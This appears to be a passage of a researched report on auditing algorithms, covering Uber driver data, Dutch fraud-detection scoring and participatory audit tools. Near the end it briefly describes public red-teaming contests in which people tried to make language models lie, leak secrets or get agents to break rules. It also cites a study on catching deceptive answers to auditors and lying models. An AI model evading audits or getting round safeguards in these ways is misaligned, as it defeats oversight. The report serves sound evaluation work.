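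Donated data come from people's real use of a service, but it is difficult to get enough donors. Campaigns in Madrid and Britain both relied on people asking Uber for their own records, and only the British one succeeded. The Spanish passengers had to make the request themselves, wait several days and forward the file, all for a study in which they had little at stake. The British drivers had their income at stake and an organisation to do the work. Even so, Worker Info Exchange often had to use lawyers and complain to regulators to get replies. The company also decides what its files contain, and the researchers lost a year of fare data because one field changed.

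Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, so 2026 has been the first full year in which researchers could request internal data. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security. They must belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research, and their project must concern "systemic risks" such as threats to fundamental rights. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data, and the platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. A simpler route covers data already public on the platform and is open to non-profits more widely. In December 2025 the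 Commission fined the social media company X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The article could help with audits of TikTok and YouTube, both of which Eticas has examined. It is of little use to drivers, because Uber, Cabify and Bolt were not designated platforms when the detailed rules took effect. The same act requires designated platforms to hire firms to audit them. The EU's Platform Work Directive is more promising for drivers. It requires platforms to tell workers and their representatives how automated systems affect them, and lets the representatives bring in an expert, whom the platform must pay for if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

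### Legal risks and a safe harbour

Most platforms' terms of use forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that testing job sites for discrimination with fake profiles would not be a crime under the act. Companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from consenting volunteers. The same year AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, ended a similar project on Instagram, saying that Facebook had threatened it.

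Auditors also take on legal duties when they collect personal data. A driver's records can show nearly a decade of his movements. Binns and colleagues did the first stage of processing on a laptop in the organisation's office and removed names before the data reached the university.

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects outsiders who follow agreed rules. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook to write one into its terms for journalists and researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues similarly asked AI developers to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2022, would have given researchers some legal protection.

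A company that makes a voluntary promise may decide for itself who acted in good faith, so independent review of suspensions matters as much as the promise. These proposals also focus on researchers and journalists, while drivers can lose their livelihood along with their account. The driver with the £64 fare learned of his 50% share by asking the passenger what they paid, which Uber forbids.

### How much access an audit needs

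Companies often object that giving auditors access would expose trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what auditors gain from more access compared with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks to simulate auditors doing an audit task, and varied all three.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average. Seeing the model's internal workings helped little, and the number of queries mattered more. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which an outsider can see. The second task was to detect a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. For a third task, detecting lies by language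 models, 100 examples with internal data from one layer worked slightly better than 3,000 examples without it.

The experiments suggest that outsiders can measure unequal prices or pay without seeing the code if they have enough records. They are in a much weaker position if the company might give them false answers. The first two tasks used small artificial models with five inputs, though, and the simulated auditors could choose how many queries to make, whereas drivers' groups have to work with whoever volunteers. Goyal and colleagues still give campaigners a useful bargaining position, because a company that refuses to open its model could offer more data instead.

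### What regulators and companies did

Vink (2023) reported in *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms* that Taxi Project meant from early on to use its audit in a legal complaint. In May 2024, Taxi Project complained to CNMC, Spain's competition authority, that the three apps were operating as a cartel, and supplied the audit as evidence. The authority already had a related case open from another taxi association's complaint in 2020.

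In March 2025 the authority closed the case without opening formal proceedings. CNMC's *Acuerdo de no incoación y archivo de las actuaciones* (2025) states that similar pricing is not in itself a sign of an offence if companies could be adapting to competitors or market conditions, and that the apps have different pricing systems. The authority used a table of eight Madrid trips from one of the complainants as evidence on prices. It showed the apps charging different amounts for the same journey at the same time. For one trip to the airport, the price was €23.10 on Bolt, €39 on Cabify and €55.10 on Uber.

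The authority was probably right that it had too little evidence of coordination, but it did not address the audit adequately. It acknowledged that Taxi Project relied on the audit but did not discuss the correlations. Eight trips at different prices cannot rebut a claim that prices move together over three months. The audit would have been much harder to ignore if it had ruled out shared changes in demand as the cause of the correlations.

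Responding to earlier press reports that Uber took as much as 47% of fares in Britain, a company spokesman said this was not the case when averaged over a week. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average weekly share. This may have been a response to drivers' complaints, but not to the study, which came out in June 2025. Worker Info Exchange has used the analysis to ask UK city governments for better public data on ride-hailing. FairFare, a similar American project, influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

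Evidence of improvement is scarcer. The strongest claim for any of Eticas's audits concerns VioGén, a Spanish police system that estimates the danger to victims of gender-based violence. In a testimonial on Eticas's web page *Community-led AI Audits*, the Ana Bella Foundation says that its work with Eticas contributed to a new version of the system and was "instrumental in saving the lives of women". The foundation was a partner in the audit, and its testimonial includes no figures for harm before and after.

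Neither audit has led to a measured rise in pay or fall in fares. Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms on working conditions, gave Cabify three points out of ten and Uber two in its 2025 report on Spain. British drivers can now see Uber's average share for the week, but when the study came out they still couldn't look up how a single fare was split.

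## Two Dutch fraud-detection algorithms: an NGO audit and a council of benefit recipients

Uber's drivers often needed lawyers and regulators to get their records from the company. Two Dutch public bodies were more willing to let outsiders examine their fraud-detection systems. DUO, the national student finance agency, hired a foundation to audit a system it had used for eleven years. The city of Amsterdam presented its system to a council of benefit recipients while still building it.

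### How DUO scored students

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant (about €2,200 a year more in 2024), and some claim it by giving a false address. From 2012 to 2023, DUO gave each recipient a risk score to help decide which homes inspectors should visit. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) published the full scoring table in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*. Students got more points the younger they were and the closer they lived to their parents. DUO added up to 30 points for certain mismatches in its age records. It then multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education: 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more meant high risk.

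For example, an 18-year-old on a low-level vocational course who lived 800 metres from her parents got 100 points, which the factor of 1.2 raised to 120. A 22-year-old university student who lived 100 kilometres away got 15 points, which the factor of 0.8 lowered to 12.

The score did not use ethnicity, but two of its three main inputs, education level and distance from parents, correlated strongly with it. In 2014, 63% of grant recipients on the lowest vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. (Students have a non-European background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe.) The share was above 40% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset these effects, because older students were more likely to have a non-European background and got fewer points.

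Under European law, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, but DUO could not show that its criteria were a sound way to do it. DataGuidance reported that the Dutch data protection authority found the criteria rested on "experience and common sense".

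### What the official statistics showed

Algorithm Audit is a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias and advises on their use. DUO did not record students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, combined DUO's files with its own and supplied counts for groups of students. The main analysis covers the 298,882 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014 or 1 February 2019. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these figures for 2014:

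| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Had a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Judged to have misused the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The table has enough data to calculate a ratio of selection rates, the kind of measure New York's hiring law uses. Inspectors visited about 1,780 of the roughly 54,700 recipients with a non-European background, or 3.2%, and about 1,030 of the other 193,900, or 0.53%. Students with a non-European background were therefore 6.1 times as likely to get a visit. Algorithm Audit's figure is 6.2 because it compares them only with students of Dutch origin.

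The score accounts for only part of this gap, since it rated students with a non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often. DUO's staff then worked down the list in order of risk and chose whom to check. Among students with a high score, they picked those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Their instructions were to leave out student houses, where students with a migration background were less likely to live, and to look at whether a student was registered with relatives. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the disparity at this stage arose.

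In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to be rated high risk (0.9 times the rate), partly because DUO did not know where many of their parents lived and put them in an "unknown" category. Staff still selected them 3.6 times as often, so an audit of the algorithm alone might have cleared the system that year.

By the figures in the table, inspectors reported misuse after about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and about 16% of visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases in the first group mostly to excessive checking, but that doesn't explain why a visit was more likely to end in a case. The students whom staff picked may have broken the rules more often, as DUO suspected, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. The evidence was sometimes little more than a conversation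 with neighbours, and DUO lost a quarter of the cases that students took to court. The random samples were too small to settle the question. The figures do show that students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

Auditors rarely have official data on origin, so Holstege and colleagues also tested a method that does without it. Their software sorts students into clusters and looks for those with an unusually high share of high-risk ratings. In the cluster with the highest share, half the students were rated high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two. This was an easy test, because the software sorted students by the same three characteristics that DUO had used to score them. The researchers also needed the official statistics to find out who was in the clusters, so the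 method is probably most useful for deciding which groups to investigate.

### From the press reports to compensation

People had raised the alarm long before the audit. According to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*, two lawyers and a student had told DUO of their suspicions, although the agency said it had never received any such signals. Events then moved quickly:

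- **June 2023:** Journalists at the Higher Education Press Agency, Investico, NOS and *Trouw* reported on 376 cases handled by 32 lawyers. In 97% of them, the student had a migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, switched off the risk score and told DUO to select students at random.
- **July 2023:** Dijkgraaf announced two investigations, one by the accountancy firm PwC for the ministry and one by Algorithm Audit for DUO.
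- **1 March 2024:** Both reports went to parliament, and the government apologised for indirect discrimination. PwC had only had migration statistics by postcode.
- **May 2024:** Algorithm Audit published its analysis of the official statistics. Dijkgraaf said they suggested the bias was worse than the ministry had thought.
- **October 2024:** A court ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a discriminatory process against a student.
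- **November 2024:** The government set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants to about 10,000 people.
- **2026:** The government accepted liability and announced a further €80 million. Those whom DUO had penalised can get €2,000 each, and about 12,000 others who had a visit can get €500.

The journalists deserve most of the credit for ending the score's use, because the minister switched it off before any audit began. Floris Holstege, who led Algorithm Audit's quantitative work, writes in *Policy work* that the minister apologised on the basis of the foundation's first report. That report reached parliament on the same day as PwC's, so the foundation deserves at most part of the credit for the apology. The timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* lists the apology under 22 May, alongside the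 second report, but the second report dates it to 1 March.

The foundation's figures may have made the repayments harder to refuse, but Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* suggests that the court ruling left the next minister, Eppo Bruins, few alternatives. The judge had added that the student would have won even without the finding of discrimination. Algorithm Audit's clearest contribution was to replace estimates based on surnames with official counts and show that much of the disparity arose after the algorithm had run.

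Students had little part in any of this. The audit relied on administrative records. The ministry and DUO consulted 83 students about the checks in 11 meetings, but by then the scandal was already public.

The delay was expensive. Based on figures in Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, administration will take half of the €80 million and €14 million of the earlier sum, or about €54 million of the €141 million for the two schemes. Some of the rest will go to students who did cheat, because the government can no longer use the evidence against them. Random selection should remove the disparity in who gets a visit, but it will not change how inspectors judge what they find.

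### Panels on which data an agency may use

Whether an agency may use a proxy such as how far someone lives from their parents is a question of values. Algorithm Audit takes such questions to panels of experts and representatives of the interests at stake. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out one panel's advice on an algorithm that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for re-examination.

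The foundation first wrote a description of the problem with input from people whom the algorithm had scored, their advocates, journalists, the city, its ombudsman and legal scholars. The panel then met in person, and the foundation wrote up the panel's conclusions. Rotterdam had not commissioned the advice and did not have to follow it. The foundation also consulted welfare recipients about their experience of re-examinations.

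The panel accepted profiling under strict conditions. It would allow a city to use age, missed appointments and living arrangements, but not postcode, sex, poor literacy, number of children or an official's impression of how assertive someone is. It also wanted cities to select some people at random, and judged Rotterdam's machine-learning method too complex to explain to those it affected. The panel was more lenient when profiling was meant to offer people help rather than catch them out.

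The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government set up after an earlier scandal over childcare benefits, went further in June 2026. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the commission wants the government to stop data-driven profiling and check people at random or check everyone. An agency that insists on profiling should first show that it is necessary and proportionate, and test it for discriminatory effects. The commission argues that random or universal checks are easier to explain and less likely to lead to a large compensation bill. They would probably catch fewer cheats per visit, though, and universal checks, such as the home visits Amsterdam's welfare department made to every applicant until 2007, are also a burden.

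### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements or turn up at an applicant's home, and more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and have a larger share of them be justified. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* obtained the model and reported on it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

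The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The final version used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcode.

Leaving out these characteristics does not guarantee fair results, as DUO's score had shown, so the city also compared the model's mistakes across groups. It first had to decide which mistakes to compare. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model:

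| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. When groups differ in how often their applications actually need investigation, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy all four. City officials chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

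By that measure, the original model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had needed investigation, it gave Western ones more weight and non-Western ones less, and it did the reverse among those who hadn't. This weakened the link between nationality and the need for investigation in the training data. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate.

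Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened the gap. The city told the journalists that it hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

### What the Participation Council wanted

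The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. It could advise the city on welfare policy, whether or not the city asked, but it had no veto. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, two years after work had begun. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, lists three objections. The council thought that treating age and some other characteristics as signs of fraud was discriminatory. It considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

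The city responded by removing age and other variables from the model and taking more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it did not accept the council's main advice, which was to stop because there shouldn't be a model at all.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to have approved. This is unfair to the council, whose argument about proportionality does not depend on emotion. Similar distrust exists outside Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which even a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly.

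The council's view of age also conflicts with that of Algorithm Audit's panel, which advised that age was acceptable. Both groups included people who spoke for those affected, so involving affected people does not by itself settle what the standard should be.

Elected politicians had even less influence at this stage. The city council learned about the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

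### The live pilot and the end of Smart Check

Smart Check assessed nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Staff reviewed each application it flagged, and a person always made the final decision. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

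The algorithm flagged too many people, probably because its cut-off for suspicion was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have raised the cut-off to account for this difference.

The reversal is harder to interpret because it could be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged about one applicant in ten, and half of the applicants were women, a gap of 22% would arise by chance almost one time in five. openresearch.amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive, which may be the fairest reading. It also says the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports had detailed counts, though it relied on the city to run the calculations. Neither source could compare the model with caseworkers judging the same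 applications, because Smart Check had replaced their initial screening during the pilot.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The team had wanted another year. Earlier that month Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended stopping. The Participation Council had given much the same advice 20 months before Groot Wassink acted, but the pilot's results seem to have been decisive. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024.

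Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose biases it had measured but not corrected, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on them. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It marks the system as out of use but still lists equal treatment and greater accuracy among its advantages.

### An audit after the harm and advice before it

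DUO's inspectors visited almost 27,000 students before anyone published a breakdown by origin. Amsterdam spent an estimated €535,000 and stopped after one pilot. The comparison favors Amsterdam because DUO's system was national and ran for eleven years, but it still suggests that checking a system before launch is much cheaper than paying compensation afterwards.

Students might have spotted some of DUO's mistakes in 2012 if it had asked them. DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation* notes that DUO treated living with a brother or an aunt as a warning sign, although the law allows such students the larger grant. A student from a family where such living arrangements are common could have explained why the rule would single out people like her. But only official statistics could reveal the sixfold gap in visits.

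If the Participation Council had had a veto, it could have spared applicants the pilot and saved the city most of the money it spent, but the city would have been less likely to discover that its caseworkers were biased. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told the journalists that the council had always said the existing system was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to work instead on the cost of living, the paperwork and its distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

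DUO is now developing a new way to detect misuse, and the education minister has promised an independent review before it starts. Amsterdam discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

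## What people without AI expertise find when they audit: the PHAWM project, WeAudit and public testing events

Amsterdam's Participation Council judged Smart Check from presentations by city staff. Nobody asked its members to test the model or decide how the city should measure its mistakes, and it isn't clear that they could have. PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), a £3.5 million British research project led from Glasgow, is trying to find out how people without AI training can do such work. It started in 2024 and brings together more than 30 researchers at seven universities with 28 partner organisations, including Public Health Scotland and the National Library of Scotland.

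### How a PHAWM audit works

In February 2026 the project released a free workbench, which is software that guides people through an audit. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes four stages:

1. An "audit instigator" describes an AI application in plain language. The instigator could be an organisation that built the application or one that is deciding whether to buy it.
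2. The instigator invites people who use the application and people its decisions affect.
3. Each participant lists good and bad effects the application might have, chooses measures for them, and judges whether the application meets these criteria. The application gets a pass or a fail on each participant's criteria.
4. The instigator collects the results and can use them to write an action plan.

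A health service might want software to predict which patients will soon need emergency care. A participant whose father rarely sees a doctor might worry that the software will overlook people like him. To check, she needs a measure, such as the share of emergency patients with few medical records whom the software flagged in advance. She also needs a threshold, the lowest result she would accept. If she sets it at 70% and the software flagged only half of these patients, it fails on her criteria, whatever the other participants decide.

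O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, present their audit method as a branching diagram. The first branch separates predictive systems, such as risk scores, from generative ones, which produce text or pictures, because a biased score and an invented fact call for different tests. The second depends on whether the system is transparent, translucent or opaque to the auditors. Each path leads to its own list of steps, and definitions of technical terms pop up on the screen. The diagram uses "event" where most auditors would write "harm". An event is anything the application causes that may affect someone, for better or worse, and participants can rate its likelihood and size. O'Hara and colleagues describe the framework as still in its early stages.

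Participants set their own criteria, but the instigator chooses whom to invite, writes the description they work from and decides what to do about the results. None of the four stages requires the instigator to publish anything. A campaign group could act as instigator, but it would have the same trouble getting records as Uber's drivers did. In Eticas's audits, by comparison, community organisations help set the scope from the start.

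### What patients, teachers and parents noticed

PHAWM designed the workbench with potential users. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three two-hour workshops in late 2024 about SPARRA, a tool that NHS Scotland uses to predict who will need emergency hospital care within a year. SPARRA covers about 80% of people in Scotland, with a new score every month, according to *PHAWM*, a page by the project's funder, Responsible AI UK. The researchers picked 12 of 96 volunteers, aged 20 to 74, for as varied a group as possible, giving priority to people from marginalised groups. Nine returned for the third workshop.

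Participants had little trouble thinking of things that could go wrong, though they didn't always describe them precisely. The researchers condensed these suggestions into seven harms, which participants rated for likelihood and impact. Most ratings were close together, but participants gave clearly higher ratings to the risk that patients with poor access to resources would get inaccurate scores and therefore late diagnoses.

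The project's main study so far is *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026). Its 17 participants were patients' representatives, teachers and parents. As well as SPARRA, they examined the School Attachment Monitor, a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. Some of the effects participants thought of do not appear in published lists of AI harms. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), the developers did not seem to have considered some of them either. Participants also insisted on recording benefits, although the researchers had at first concentrated on risks.

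These were workshops for designing an audit tool, so they are better evidence about how people approach an audit than about SPARRA or the attachment monitor. The university does not report any change to either application as a result of the workshops.

Local knowledge can also change what counts as a fault. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran four workshops with 22 public school educators on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu, where schools must include Hawaiian language and culture in their teaching. In an example from the paper, ChatGPT answered a question about Captain Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi by saying that the islanders welcomed him at first, that tensions grew and that he died there in 1779. It left out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. A test that checks only whether each statement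 is accurate would not detect these omissions.

The educators wanted tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problematic passages. They also wanted to trace the genealogy of a source, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice. Plenty of existing software can list sources, but a list of web links would not show their genealogy. Zhao and colleagues caution that the particular harms and designs may not apply elsewhere.

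### Turning a worry into a measure

The PHAWM participants found it much harder to say how to measure the problems they had identified. They told the researchers they felt daunted, and the task took them a long time. For the harm they ranked first, they mostly suggested parity, which here would mean checking whether patients with poor access to resources get the same average score as everyone else.

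Parity is easy to understand, but here it could hide the harm they were worried about. Suppose SPARRA gives 1,000 poorer patients and 1,000 better-off patients the same average risk, 12%, and so passes the parity test. A year later, 120 of the better-off patients have had an emergency admission, as predicted, but so have 180 of the poorer ones. The tool missed a third of the admissions in the poorer group, and it passed because it gave a sicker group the same average risk. A better test would compare predicted with actual admissions within each group.

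A statistician could have explained this in a few minutes, so the difficulty seems fixable. Participants responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of measures others had used. But such help may also steer them. Someone who picks from a list of ten standard measures will probably audit for problems that experts already know how to measure.

Missing data are harder to fix. Participants wanted to identify patients with poor access to resources by their income or employment status, but SPARRA's data include neither. Scotland's ranking of neighbourhoods by deprivation could serve as a rough substitute, although it would misclassify poor people who live in rich areas. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues suggest that an audit should report gaps like this and that developers may have to collect more data. Patients might reasonably object if the health service recorded everyone's income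 for an audit.

Experts struggle with measures too. Amsterdam had to choose among four that gave conflicting results. The attachment monitor has an even more basic problem. Responsible AI UK notes that there is no agreement about its ground truth, the correct answers against which to check the software. If psychologists disagree about a child's attachment, nobody can calculate an error rate that all of them will accept.

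### From individual verdicts to a certificate

Some participants disliked having to mark parts of a system as a pass or a fail, and suggested a third option for effects that fit neither. For example, a high SPARRA score might prompt a nurse to visit a frail man, but also lead a hurried doctor to assume that treatment won't help him. People might use a third option to avoid awkward decisions, so the workbench should at least require them to give a reason for choosing it.

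Certification needs one public verdict, but a PHAWM audit produces one per participant. Suppose eleven of twelve participants pass the hospital predictor, and the twelfth fails it because it overlooks homeless people such as her brother. A certificate based on the majority verdict would conceal the failure she found, while requiring unanimity would give every participant a veto. The verdicts also depend on whom the instigator invited, so two hospitals could audit the same software and reach opposite conclusions. One solution would be to certify only the quality of the audit.

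PHAWM's published aims do not make clear what it would certify. The Digital Humanities Institute's *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies* promises a certification framework "for participatory AI auditing", which suggests a certificate for audits. Responsible AI UK writes that the team will "work towards" a framework "for AI solutions", which suggests a certificate for products. When the workbench came out, the University of Glasgow said the team was developing training and "support for certification" to help organisations adopt it, which could mean a certificate for the organisations. None of these descriptions names a standard or a certifying body. The project runs until March 2028, so it may still produce both.

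### Reports that a developer can use

WeAudit, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, helps ordinary users of image generators write reports that are more useful to developers than a complaint that a picture "looks racist". A user types in two prompts, such as "a nurse" and "a surgeon", and compares the two sets of pictures side by side. She can look at what others have found and discuss it with them before filling in a structured report on what she saw and why it might be harmful. The comparison is important because a stereotype rarely shows in a single picture, whereas a page of male surgeons next to a page of female nurses suggests a pattern.

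The researchers tested WeAudit with users for three weeks, then interviewed people who work on generative AI in industry. The results, published in 2025, showed that WeAudit helped users notice and think through possible harms, and describe them in ways that practitioners could act on. WeAudit produced findings that practitioners viewed favourably, but the interviews don't show that companies would respond by spending money on repairs, or that any system improved.

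*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* focuses on the people who receive audit reports. Four practitioners who evaluate AI in online retail worked through records from audits in which an AI assistant had helped the auditors, and the researchers looked at what else the practitioners needed before they could act. Four people from one industry are too few to generalise from, but more studies should examine this question, because a developer who can't reproduce a problem, or can't tell whether it affects ten customers or ten thousand, can easily justify setting the report aside.

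Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* describes a collaboration between the WeAudit team and eBay to improve AI-written product descriptions, in which people check quality with help from AI. Working with the company makes it more likely that someone will read the results, but it probably also means that participants check what eBay wants checked. A seller's idea of a bad product description may differ from a buyer's.

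People who never join a study also run into faulty AI systems. Kallina and colleagues see value in a direct channel through which users and affected people can report harms after launch, and the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI recommended that developers collect regular feedback at that stage. Such a channel can run for years, unlike a two-hour workshop. However, it collects reports only from people who know that an AI system was involved.

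### Public testing events since 2023

The best-known large-scale attempt to involve the public took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Over three days, 2,244 people spent up to 50 minutes each red teaming language models from eight developers, which means deliberately trying to make them fail. Participants chose from 21 challenges, which included getting a model to state a falsehood, reveal a secret or make a discriminatory claim. One student got a model to agree that nine plus ten is 21. Some participants were security professionals and others were newcomers, including students whom the organisers had brought in from community colleges.

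The organisers, who included the non-profit Humane Intelligence, counted 17,469 conversations and accepted 2,702 (15%) as successful. That rate is a poor guide to how often the models failed in normal use, because participants were trying to make them fail and were short of time. The failures were also not all equally serious, as the sum shows.

It is much less clear what the companies did with the results. They received the findings about their own models, but the organisers kept the models anonymous in public. The eight competitors may not have agreed to take part otherwise, but anonymity also kept outsiders from checking later whether a particular company had fixed the problems participants found. Raji and Buolamwini could make that kind of check when they retested the companies that Gender Shades had named. The models are now long out of date.

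At DEF CON in 2024, 495 participants tested OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. To succeed, they had to show that the model's documentation was wrong or left out something users needed to know. A panel from the institute judged the reports, revised the documentation where it agreed, and paid cash rewards. This was closer to an audit than the 2023 event, because participants compared the model with what its maker had written about it. It was also clearer who would respond to their reports. But correcting the documentation only warns people about a flaw and does not remove it from the model.

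In late 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supported an exercise with an open online round and a two-day final near Washington, where a few dozen people found 139 new ways in which AI systems could misbehave. *Wired* reported in 2025 that the institute had finished a report on the exercise but never published it. Also in late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. AI companies are often short of this kind of expertise, particularly in languages other than English. More than 300 other people took part online, and the regulator published its results within a few months.

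The largest competitions since then have tested security. In 2025, entrants to a contest by the company Gray Swan made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. In a later contest, with results published in 2026, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Developers can use these attacks as test cases. But the contests attract skilled people who compete for prizes, and the organisers decide in advance what counts as a failure, so the results reveal little about what a patient or a teacher would notice.

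### Do non-experts find what experts miss?

Researchers in this field often treat it as settled that users find problems experts miss. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, write that expert audits often miss significant problems that users readily identify, and O'Hara and colleagues make a similar claim. Both papers rely partly on the same two earlier studies of how ordinary users come across biased behaviour. Those studies are useful, but the agreement between the two papers should not be counted as independent confirmation.

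The most direct evidence comes from IndieLabel, a web tool that let laypeople audit Perspective API, widely used software that rates how toxic a comment is. Each person rated a small number of comments, and IndieLabel used these ratings to predict how that person would rate many others. Participants could then look for systematic disagreements between their predicted ratings and the software's. According to Stanford, the group found the problems that technical experts had already discovered, as well as some biases that nobody had flagged before, including a tendency to miss veiled hate and to penalise slurs that minorities have reclaimed.

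The studies differ a lot in how they compare non-experts with experts, if they do so at all:

| Study or event | Participants | What they examined | Comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndieLabel | 17 | Software for rating toxic comments | Problems known from earlier expert audits |
| Di Campli San Vito and colleagues | 17 | Two health-related tools | Published lists of AI harms |
| Jackson and colleagues | 110 | 13 scenarios of government AI | Experts' coding of severity |
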